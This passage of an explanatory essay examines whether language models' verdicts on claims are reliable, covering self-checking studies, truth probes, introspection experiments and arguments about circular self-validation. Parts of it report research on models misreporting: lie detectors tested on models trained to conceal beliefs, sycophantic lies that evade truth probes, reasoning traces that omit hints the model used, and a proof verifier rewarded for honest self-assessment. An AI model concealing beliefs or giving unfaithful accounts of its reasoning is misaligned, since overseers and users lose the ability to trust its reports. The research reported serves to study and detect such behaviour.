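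The theorem does rule out a calibrated model that rarely gives wrong answers even though its probabilities don't separate valid replies from wrong ones. Only experiments can settle whether models are better at judging answers than at giving them.

### Early experiments

In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but output "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradicted themselves like this. A model that always endorsed its own answers would pass a simple consistency test, so for some tasks they asked for either a correct or a deliberately wrong answer and checked whether the model's later verdict matched the request. For other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. Chance performance was 50%.

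GPT-4 was consistent 95% of the time on trivia, 76% on arithmetic and 62% on puzzles that required changing one number in a sum to reach a new total. But consistency is different from accuracy, since a model can fail the arithmetic test by giving a right answer when asked for a wrong one. A verdict of "False" helps the user only if most of the answers that receive it are wrong.

There is some evidence that a model is more likely to be wrong when its answer conflicts with its verdict on that answer. Li and colleagues discarded such cases from the outputs of an open model, Alpaca-30B, and trained it on the rest without telling it which answers were correct. Its answers and verdicts both became more accurate, which suggests that the discarded cases contained more than their share of errors. The training also raised the model's consistency from 60% to 93%, leaving fewer conflicts that could help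 identify errors.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that models can produce work they do not understand. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at writing an acceptable response but did worse than people at choosing the correct response from a list. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then claimed that the story mentioned only one design.

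These results compare models with people, and a model can be worse than people at selecting responses but still better at selecting them than at writing them. The experiment with summaries is more directly relevant to verdicts, because a user rarely needs help rejecting an absurd claim.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them and then answering again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. A model that retries only when it is wrong cannot replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question it can improve its score just by picking another option.

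| Model and test | First answer | After review, stopping when correct | After two reviews, without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

When models reviewed their own answers without outside help, accuracy fell in every comparison. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it made a change, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than corrected a wrong one. Asking it to look for problems may have encouraged needless changes. Taking the majority answer from several attempts worked better. In a separate test on the same problems, a version of GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time with one answer and 88.2%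 with a vote among nine.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the middle of step-by-step solutions by a range of open models, and the models often corrected them as they continued. This shows that models can recover from an error without outside feedback. But a planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one, because the model might never have made it.

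### Answers from memory

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether base models could filter their own answers. A model answered each question 128 times and scored every answer, and the researchers kept the high-scoring ones. The generation-verification gap is then

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of the answers it keeps after scoring them are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the scores were unrelated to the truth.

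On a large set of factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for all the Qwen-2 models tested. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, and filtering improved this by at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues conclude that recalling a fact and checking it depend on the same knowledge, so checking adds almost nothing.

That is compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that a model could predict fairly well which trivia questions it would get right, because Song and colleagues define the gap by comparing different answers to the same question. Suppose a model knows the capital of France but has no idea when Kalai was born. If it calls "Paris" true and every birthday it produces false, its gap is zero, since filtering its guesses can't produce the right date. A user could still learn from its verdicts which answer to trust. Verdicts on remembered facts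 can therefore help a user recognize when the model is guessing, even when they can't help the model find a better answer.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether models can check facts that someone else supplies. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models never saw the test questions during training. They learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and at some points they verified facts with accuracy well above chance but produced almost no correct answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

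They looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which vary in how often people write about them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, so it was almost seven times as likely to accept a correct score as a wrong one.

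Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on their two scores are independent, it accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's 70% of the time, and does the reverse 2.4% of the time. The rest of the time it accepts both or neither. If they had asked the model for the score instead, it would have given Alice's half the time. The verdicts are more useful to them, but partly because Alice supplied the correct score.

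This result is compatible with Song and colleagues' near-zero gap. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested candidates from outside the model, while Song and colleagues tested answers the model had produced. A model is likely to judge its own wrong answer plausible, and so to reject it less readily than an altered score.

The advantage also disappears for very obscure facts, which models can neither produce nor verify, and shrinks for well-known ones, which they can both produce and verify. More reasoning did not close the gap in the commercial models, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 declined most requests to produce the more obscure facts but held back less when asked to verify them.

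Models can be worse at judging claims than at answering questions when facts have changed. Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on new versions of the invented facts. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer. When asked for verdicts, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, because their training text did not include the fact that the old one was now false. The commercial models had a weaker form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the stated position a week earlier or later. Someone who wants to know who currently holds an office may therefore do better to ask a model for the name than to ask whether a particular person holds it.

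### Calculations and proofs

An answer may be easy to check in principle but still too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues gave models four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking their solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles without filtering and 25.8% with it. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen examples of checking mathematics during training, but not of checking Sudoku.

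On school mathematics, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with the computing power used in pretraining, at least when models explained their scores. A given checker helped stronger models less because their errors were harder to catch. Repeated filtering and retraining stopped helping after two or three rounds. By then the models gave less varied answers and had lost some rare correct ones.

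*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems did not make them better at verifying their solutions, even on the same task, but training them to verify their solutions improved both abilities.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the most elaborate attempt to train a checker for mathematical proofs. Rewards for correct final answers had left models with a habit of approving flawed proofs. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade model-written proofs as 0 for fundamentally flawed, 0.5 for minor errors and 1 for complete. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its grade, with the reward

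1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|.

A verifier could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while reporting a fault that wasn't there. So they trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself gave these scores. The accuracy of the predicted grades stayed the same.

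When the model had to write and assess a proof in one go, it still tended to call the proof correct, even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded honest self-assessment, giving it a weight of 0.24 and the proof a weight of 0.76. If a proof deserves 0, the model receives 0.24 for grading it 0 for sound reasons and nothing for grading it 1. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1.

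The final model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were complete. Repetition helps because only one check has to find a flaw. If each check had a 10% chance of finding a flaw, independently of the others, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases. But more checks won't help if the model can't recognize that kind of flaw.

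Human experts then graded the best proofs. They judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and when a proof fell short, the model had usually identified a real fault in it. The experts' grades are much stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores, although they cover only 24 competition problems.

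Software is a weaker case because, although a computer can run a program and compare the result with the correct one, somebody has to specify the correct result. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that model-written checks reject too many correct alternatives. It also cites a study in which models were better at generating test oracles, the rules for deciding whether a program's result is right, than at classifying which oracles were correct. A model's own tests may therefore contain the same kinds of mistake as its program.

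### Where a verdict adds information

A second pass through the same network can use information that the first answer left unused, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from both the weights and the prompt. For example, a model that guesses 83 and 97 as the factors of a number can then multiply them, which it may not have done when guessing. In mathematics, logic puzzles and code with sound tests, checking can therefore reveal an error in the answer, provided the model can do the check and actually does it.

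When a model checks a claim from memory, its verdict is most useful if the user supplied the claim and the model learned the fact too weakly to recall it reliably. If the model produced the claim itself, the verdict can still indicate whether the model was guessing, but it is a poor way to choose between several guesses. A correct "False" about Kalai's birthday leaves 364 other dates, and the model needs a source that contains the right one.

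## Whether a verdict reports what the model internally represents

Suppose two models both output "True" when a user asks whether Paris is in France. In the first model, an internal state that differs between true and false statements makes "True" more probable. In the second, "True" is probable because "Paris" and "France" often occur together. The two models will agree on most simple statements about cities, but if the claim is "Paris is not in France", the second model may output "True" again because both names still appear.

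To learn what kind of cause a verdict has, we need to find out whether the model encodes the truth of the claim, whether its verdict depends on that encoding, and whether it can report that dependence. A model can encode something without using it in its verdicts. Villuri and colleagues' small model did this when it answered YES to both valid and invalid conclusions.

### How to train a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values and runs each one through the model. She records the activations at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, because only the end of a statement can reflect all the words before it. This gives a long list of numbers, **h**, for each statement. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

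P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w**·**h** + *b*))).

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* to fit the known truth values, without changing the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements, preferably about another topic, since a probe trained on cities may have learned something that holds only for cities.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without giving them any truth values. They paired each yes-or-no question with both answers. One answer must be right and the other wrong, so the probe's probabilities for them, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, should add up to 1 and should not both be near 0.5. Training minimised

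(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Burns and colleagues trained probes on language models' activations to assign probabilities to a statement and its negation. The training loss is low when the two probabilities add up to about 1 and one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25. On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its probe remained about as accurate as before. Its activations apparently still separated right answers from wrong ones when its outputs had become less reliable.

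### What a probe may have found instead

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that a probe can easily learn something other than truth. Using a model with about 30 billion parameters, they trained probes on true and false statements about several topics. The probes correctly classified 81–83% of a new set of scientific statements but only 37–41% of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

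Burns and colleagues' method did no better in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even though the probes satisfied the training formula almost perfectly. At the last layer, a probe gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. These averages satisfy the formula because they add up to about 1 and are far from 0.5, but they show only that the probe had learned to detect the word "not".

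Levinstein and Herrmann think that even a probe that handles negation correctly might not detect truth itself. It might instead detect whether a statement is true and commonly believed, or true and in the style of Wikipedia. Using statements with known truth values can't easily rule this out, because most statements that researchers can label as true are also commonly believed. Requiring probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't rule it out either, since the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't.

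Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that some probes detect close association rather than truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements therefore can't succeed by detecting association. It also can't succeed by detecting probable text, because the correlation between truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities was 0.85 for affirmative statements but −0.63 for negated ones.

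They also found signs that larger models encode truth in a more general way. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the activations for "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" separated true statements from false ones in opposite directions, whereas in a 70-billion-parameter model they did so in the same direction.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks these results against a baseline that uses only the wording of the statements. After training on number comparisons, the baseline scores 0.49 on Spanish translations, about chance, while the probes for both models score 0.97. This is strong evidence that those probes found more than a pattern in the wording. A harder test is to train on "larger than" and test on "smaller than". The baseline then scores 0.00, because the numbers that made the first kind of statement true make the second kind false. The smaller model's probe scores 0.07,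 and the larger model's scores 0.55, barely above chance.

A probe's success also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts classified such facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both affirmative and negated statements. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no encoding of truth anywhere. The difference between layers doesn't directly explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, though, because they used layers near the end of the network.

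### Whether probes work on new topics

Probes trained on simple facts can transfer surprisingly well to other material. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), such probes judged answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, better than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports good transfer between statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Training on word meanings worked better than training on cities, probably because they covered more subjects.

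*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches a much more negative conclusion. Its probes failed when the test task differed markedly from the training task, and probes trained on different tasks had little in common. This may be compatible with the more positive findings if simple facts about different subjects share an encoding that other tasks do not use. The model's knowledge of the subject probably matters too, since a probe cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which argues that encodings of truth rely on superficial resemblance, a probe of an 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.84 on anatomy exam questions, where the model's accuracy was 68%, and 0.61 on abstract algebra questions, where accuracy was 34%.

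Sycophancy is a harder case for probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but did not detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together worked on all of them. The model therefore has a shared encoding, but a researcher needs examples of sycophancy to find it. Probes transferred better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models than in chat models, so chat training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect with an ordinary truth probe.

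In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to conceal a belief and say the opposite. Cooney checked that the hidden beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and affected their behaviour in other tasks. Every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the checks favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

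Simply asking the model can work fairly well by comparison. In 2025, Anthropic had models classify their own statements as truthful or not, and the models achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. The statements included lies that the models had been fine-tuned to tell, although the fine-tuning had not taught them to defend those lies when questioned. Anthropic's best method scored 0.88.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

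Probes have also found facts that rarely appear in a model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a question by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one scored higher. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two right and four wrong candidate answers made eight pairs. When answers were scored by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would produce them, the right answer scored higher in three pairs. When they were scored by the probability that the model would call them "True", it scored higher in five. With the probe's scores, it was higher in all eight.

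Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. For 9% of the questions, none of the samples was right, but when they added the right answer to the list, the probe scored it above every wrong one. The models therefore encoded something about the answer that repeated sampling did not reveal. The probe outperformed the best score based on token probabilities by 57% for Gemma but by only 14% for Llama.

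This hidden knowledge was of limited use for finding answers. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Much of what the probe could detect would therefore have helped only someone who already had the right answer and wanted to check it. They would also need access to the activations and a trained probe.

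### Whether the verdict depends on the encoding

Levinstein and Herrmann use a story to explain why an accurate probe may not show what a model believes. Someone predicts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing his answers. These predictions are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle does not believe them, since he buys shares according to his own forecasts. A probe may likewise extract accurate information that does not guide the model's outputs.

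They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Testing the second condition requires an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the verdict.

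Marks and Tegmark gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. They copied these into the Chicago run one at a time to see which made the output "TRUE" more probable. The activations at the end of the statement had a large effect, as did those at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the output was already forming.

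This doesn't prove that the activations at the end of the statement encode truth, because they might also carry the information that the city is Toronto. Marks and Tegmark therefore changed the activations only along the direction that a probe found. This made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is much better evidence that their verdicts depended on the encoding. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gave the most effective directions. Probes trained by other methods were about as accurate, but their directions had less effect on the verdict. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe found.

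These verdicts concerned simple, uncontroversial statements, and no user was pressing the model to agree. In other settings, the same model's verdicts may depend less on such an encoding. For instance, after preference training, Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant could still identify the facts about a product in multiple-choice questions, but what it told shoppers depended much less on those facts.

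### Whether a model can report its own states

If a verdict depends on an internal encoding of truth, a model might be able to report that it does. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. A model can meet this definition by correctly estimating its sampling temperature from a sentence it has just written, since the temperature affected the sentence.

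Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that anyone could make the same estimate by reading the sentence. They count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get using the same amount of computation or less. People seem to have this kind of access to their own hunger, which others must infer from their faces or from what they say. Song and colleagues found that models were no better at estimating their own temperature than other models' temperatures. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the estimates followed the style of the text rather than the actual temperature setting.

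Another 2025 study led by Song concerns judgements that are more like verdicts. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. If a model's judgements were based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's, but they did not. This suggests that "this sentence sounds wrong to me" would be a poor description of how the model reached its answer. The answer may still be right, since a model can judge grammar well by some other route.

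The survey calls the evidence on introspection mixed because a study by Binder and colleagues supports it. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* how a similar result can mislead. Earlier researchers had found that models could learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input text alone, and these did just as well, so the models' success didn't require access to their internal states.

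Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) avoid this problem by planting a concept in a model's activations and asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. The concept doesn't appear in the text, so someone who reads only the text can't identify it. Lindsey concludes that models can report such states accurately but do so inconsistently. A model might name the concept correctly without introspecting, because planting the concept of love might simply make the word "love" more probable. Lindsey therefore also requires that the model register something about its own state before or while reporting it.

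Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of the input. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual. This could explain why a model says that a thought is present, but not how it identifies the thought correctly.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) gives a more detailed account of how models name such concepts. For each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

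They also split the activation patterns for whole concepts into a part made up of these word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but replacing that part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the remainder. Some difference was to be expected because Gurnee and colleagues had chosen the directions for their effect on output words.

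Their planting experiment is harder to explain in that way. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message, the model output the word only where it had to name the planted concept, not earlier in its reply. It named the concept correctly in most trials. The model's reply seems to have begun with a ready-made claim to have detected a thought, so the experiment is a better test of whether the model can name a concept than of whether it can detect one. Whether this counts as introspection by Song and colleagues' standard depends on what the third party is allowed to see, because a researcher with access to the activations could name the concept, but someone with only the transcript could not.

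Other results from the same work suggest that a verdict can depend on information the model cannot report. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". They then inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked whether the passage switched languages. The model answered "Yes" with or without the replacement, so this verdict did not depend on the representation that determined its report. Removing the strongest word directions left MMLU scores almost unchanged, while accuracy on questions requiring an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero.

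The survey also describes direct evidence that models leave out causes of their answers. In experiments, researchers planted hints in the prompt, and the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A user who asks why a model called a claim true may therefore receive a good argument that had little influence on the verdict.

### What standing requires

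On a reliabilist view, a verdict's standing depends on whether the process that produces it separates true claims from false ones. The model doesn't have to report anything about itself. Nor does a probe have to be able to find an encoding of truth, because the verdict may depend on the facts through many small differences in the activations that no simple probe can detect. An encoding of truth that has no effect on the output can give standing to the probe's reading, but not to the verdict.

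Evidence about what a model's verdicts depend on can help a reliabilist decide whether a good record on one kind of statement is a reason to trust the model on another. If its verdicts about cities depend on the association between names, a perfect score on affirmative statements is no reason to trust its verdict on a negated one. If they depend on an encoding that works for both affirmative and negated statements, the same score is some reason to trust it.

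On a reflective view, the system must also have grounds for relying on its own verdict. A model would need at least some access to what its verdict depends on, and the experiments support such access mainly for planted concepts and simple choices, not for the causes of verdicts on truth. Even accurate introspection would not be enough. BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, might know that his belief about the president came from clairvoyance and still have no idea how often his clairvoyance is right.

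## Whether a system can vouch for its own verdicts

A user who wants to know how often a chatbot's verdicts are right might ask it. A developer can do the same on a larger scale by having a model answer 1,000 questions, mark its own answers and report the score. Anyone who treats that score as a reason to rely on the model is already trusting the model's verdicts, because each mark is itself a verdict by the model.

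Epistemic circularity is relying on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) illustrates it with perception. A woman sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and a friend looks and confirms it. If people check a large sample of perceptual beliefs this way, find that 97% are true, and conclude that perception is reliable, they have relied on perception for every check. A camera would not avoid the circularity, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

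Alston distinguished this from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Here the premises are about goldfinches and the like, and none states that perception is reliable. The people checking assume that it is reliable in practice, by trusting what they see.

### The fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge but has no information about how accurate it is. When it reads full, she concludes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads full, so she combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After repeating this for weeks, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

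Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism. If the gauge is accurate, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank come from a reliable process, and so do her beliefs about where the needle points. Combining these beliefs and generalising from many cases are legitimate forms of inference. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she knows her gauge is reliable, which is hard to believe.

A reliabilist can reply that Roxanne's way of testing gauges is unreliable as a whole, because it would give a perfect score to any gauge, including one stuck on full. This reply assesses the test as a single process rather than step by step, so it needs some answer to the generality problem. Whether or not the reply saves reliabilism, it identifies the flaw in the test, which is that no reading could have counted against the gauge.

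A model that always endorses its own answers would similarly give itself 100%. Most models sometimes reject their own answers, so their marks can be more informative than Roxanne's test. Suppose that a model accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, like the evaluator in the earlier 1,000-answer example. If a fraction *a* of its answers are correct, then

self-reported score = 0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.6*a*.

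If a model marking its own answers accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, its score will be 72% when 70% of its answers are right and 42% when 20% are right. The score rises with accuracy, so it is some evidence of accuracy. But nobody can interpret it without knowing the two acceptance rates, which self-marking does not reveal. If the model accepted 60% of its wrong answers instead of 30%, a score of 72% would mean that only 40% of its answers were right. Finding the rates takes an answer key, and someone who has a key for these questions can use it to mark the answers directly.

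A bad score on a self-test is easier to interpret than a good one. If a model gives an answer and then calls the same answer false, one of the two outputs must be wrong. Seeing this does not require trusting the model, so the problem of self-refutation does not arise. A self-test can therefore expose errors, but passing it does not establish reliability.

### What the human parallel concedes

A defender of AI verdicts can reply that people are no better off, since nobody can validate human faculties without using some human faculty. Alston called a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability would need premises from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. For example, the argument that perception must be reliable because it helps us predict and control events itself relies on perception,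 since we have to look to find out whether the predictions came true.

Alston suggested that a belief based on sensory experience can be justified even if the person has not first shown that the senses are reliable, provided there are no strong reasons against it. The premises of the circular argument can then be justified, and they can justify its conclusion. If we first required grounds for trusting the senses, we would also need grounds for trusting those grounds, and so on without end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many current theories of knowledge also allow people to learn from such arguments.

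Alston accepted that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, because that person will not accept the premises. He also accepted that it cannot provide what he called full reflective assurance, in which a person has shown that every premise is justified. To show that beliefs based on perception are justified, we would need to show that we are justified in taking perception to be reliable, which is where we started, and the argument would then be logically circular.

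Circularity alone is no reason to rank a machine's verdicts below a person's, because a person can't prove their own reliability without relying on their own judgment either. If models have beliefs and Alston is right, a reliable model might justify its belief in its own reliability by marking its own answers. But an unreliable model could give itself the same score without being justified, so self-marking can't distinguish the two.

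The parallel helps the user much less. If she does not yet trust the model, a circular argument cannot rationally persuade her. She also does not have to rely on one, because a chatbot is not a basic source for her. She can check its verdicts against records, calculators or an answer key, just as Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank. She must trust her eyes to read the key, but she has to trust them whatever she does, so this is no special reason to doubt the result.

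### Whether one model can support another's claims

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that, in the usual kind of agent software, a second model cannot establish a model's reliability when the model cannot do so itself. An agent is a program in which a language model can call tools such as databases. In the paper's example, an agent asks a tool for an expert assessment of a task's risk. The tool merely passes the question to a second language model, which outputs "High risk", and the program treats this output as an observation, as it would a database record. The paper calls this semantic laundering, because the claim gains a higher status just by passing through a trusted interface.

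They define the warrant of a claim *P* as a pair:

warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩

Here *O* is the set of observations that support *P*, and *I* is the set of rules for inferring *P* from them. A step in reasoning counts as epistemically relevant only if it increases the warrant by adding new observations or new validated rules. A rule is validated if something external, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm, has established that it is correct. Text generated by a language model does not qualify.

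Their theorem makes three assumptions about the program:

1. The agent's claims and the tools' results belong to the same type, and the program treats them as interchangeable.
2. The program accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. The program assigns each claim a status, which determines whether to assert it, assert it conditionally or refuse to assert it. Claims generated by models can influence this status.

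In the proof, the agent generates a claim, *p*₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns *p*₂. The program accepts *p*₂ as an observation (by the second assumption), and *p*₂ can influence the status of *p*₁ (by the third). But *p*₂ is a claim of the same type as *p*₁, and Romanchuk and Bondar hold that the same epistemic process produced both. They conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such a program. They add that using one model to judge another is unsound unless the program distinguishes generated claims from observations, and that a better second model would not help.

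The weak step in the proof is inferring that two verdicts come from the same process because they are of the same type. Two witnesses' statements are both testimony, but a court that checks one against the other is not reasoning in a circle unless one witness copied the other. Two language models may in effect have copied each other if they learned the same mistakes from the same text. The proof does not settle whether they did, which is an empirical question.

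The theorem also shows only that the justification is circular. The stronger claim, that a second model's approval adds no warrant, comes from the definition of epistemic relevance. Suppose a second radiologist examines a scan without seeing the first one's report and reaches the same diagnosis. Her agreement seems to add nothing under this definition, because there is no new scan and nobody has proved that her method is correct. Yet the patient surely has more reason to believe the diagnosis than before. The definition excludes a fallible, partly independent check by stipulation. A regulator who wants to trace every decision back to data may find this strict notion of warrant useful, but a user deciding what to believe needs a broader one.

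Romanchuk and Bondar are right that programs should record where a claim came from. In another of their examples, a model suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65, and the program files this as an observation and lets the system assert it without qualification. They propose labelling each tool as an observer, a computation or a generator, and keeping the output of generators out of the observations, which would prevent this mistake. But they go too far in also proposing to treat every generated claim as weak. Shao and colleagues' proof checker is a generator, and human experts largely confirmed its verdicts.

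### What a second check is worth

The value of a second check depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. In the 1,000-answer example, the evaluator accepted 630 correct answers and 90 wrong ones. Its approval therefore tripled the odds that an answer was correct, bringing them to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%.

Suppose a second evaluator has the same error rates, but its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Of the answers the first evaluator accepted, the second accepts 567 correct ones and 27 wrong ones. Its approval again triples the odds that an answer is correct, to 21 to 1, which is a probability of 95.5%. A copy of the first evaluator would accept all 720 answers, so the probability would stay at 87.5% however many copies were added.

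Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose the second evaluator accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the first accepted. Its overall error rates can still be the same, so testing each evaluator separately would not show the difference.

| Second evaluator | Correct answers both accept | Wrong answers both accept | Jointly accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 567 | 27 | 95.5% |
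| Accepts 60% of the first one's false acceptances | 567 | 54 | 91.3% |
| Exact copy | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |

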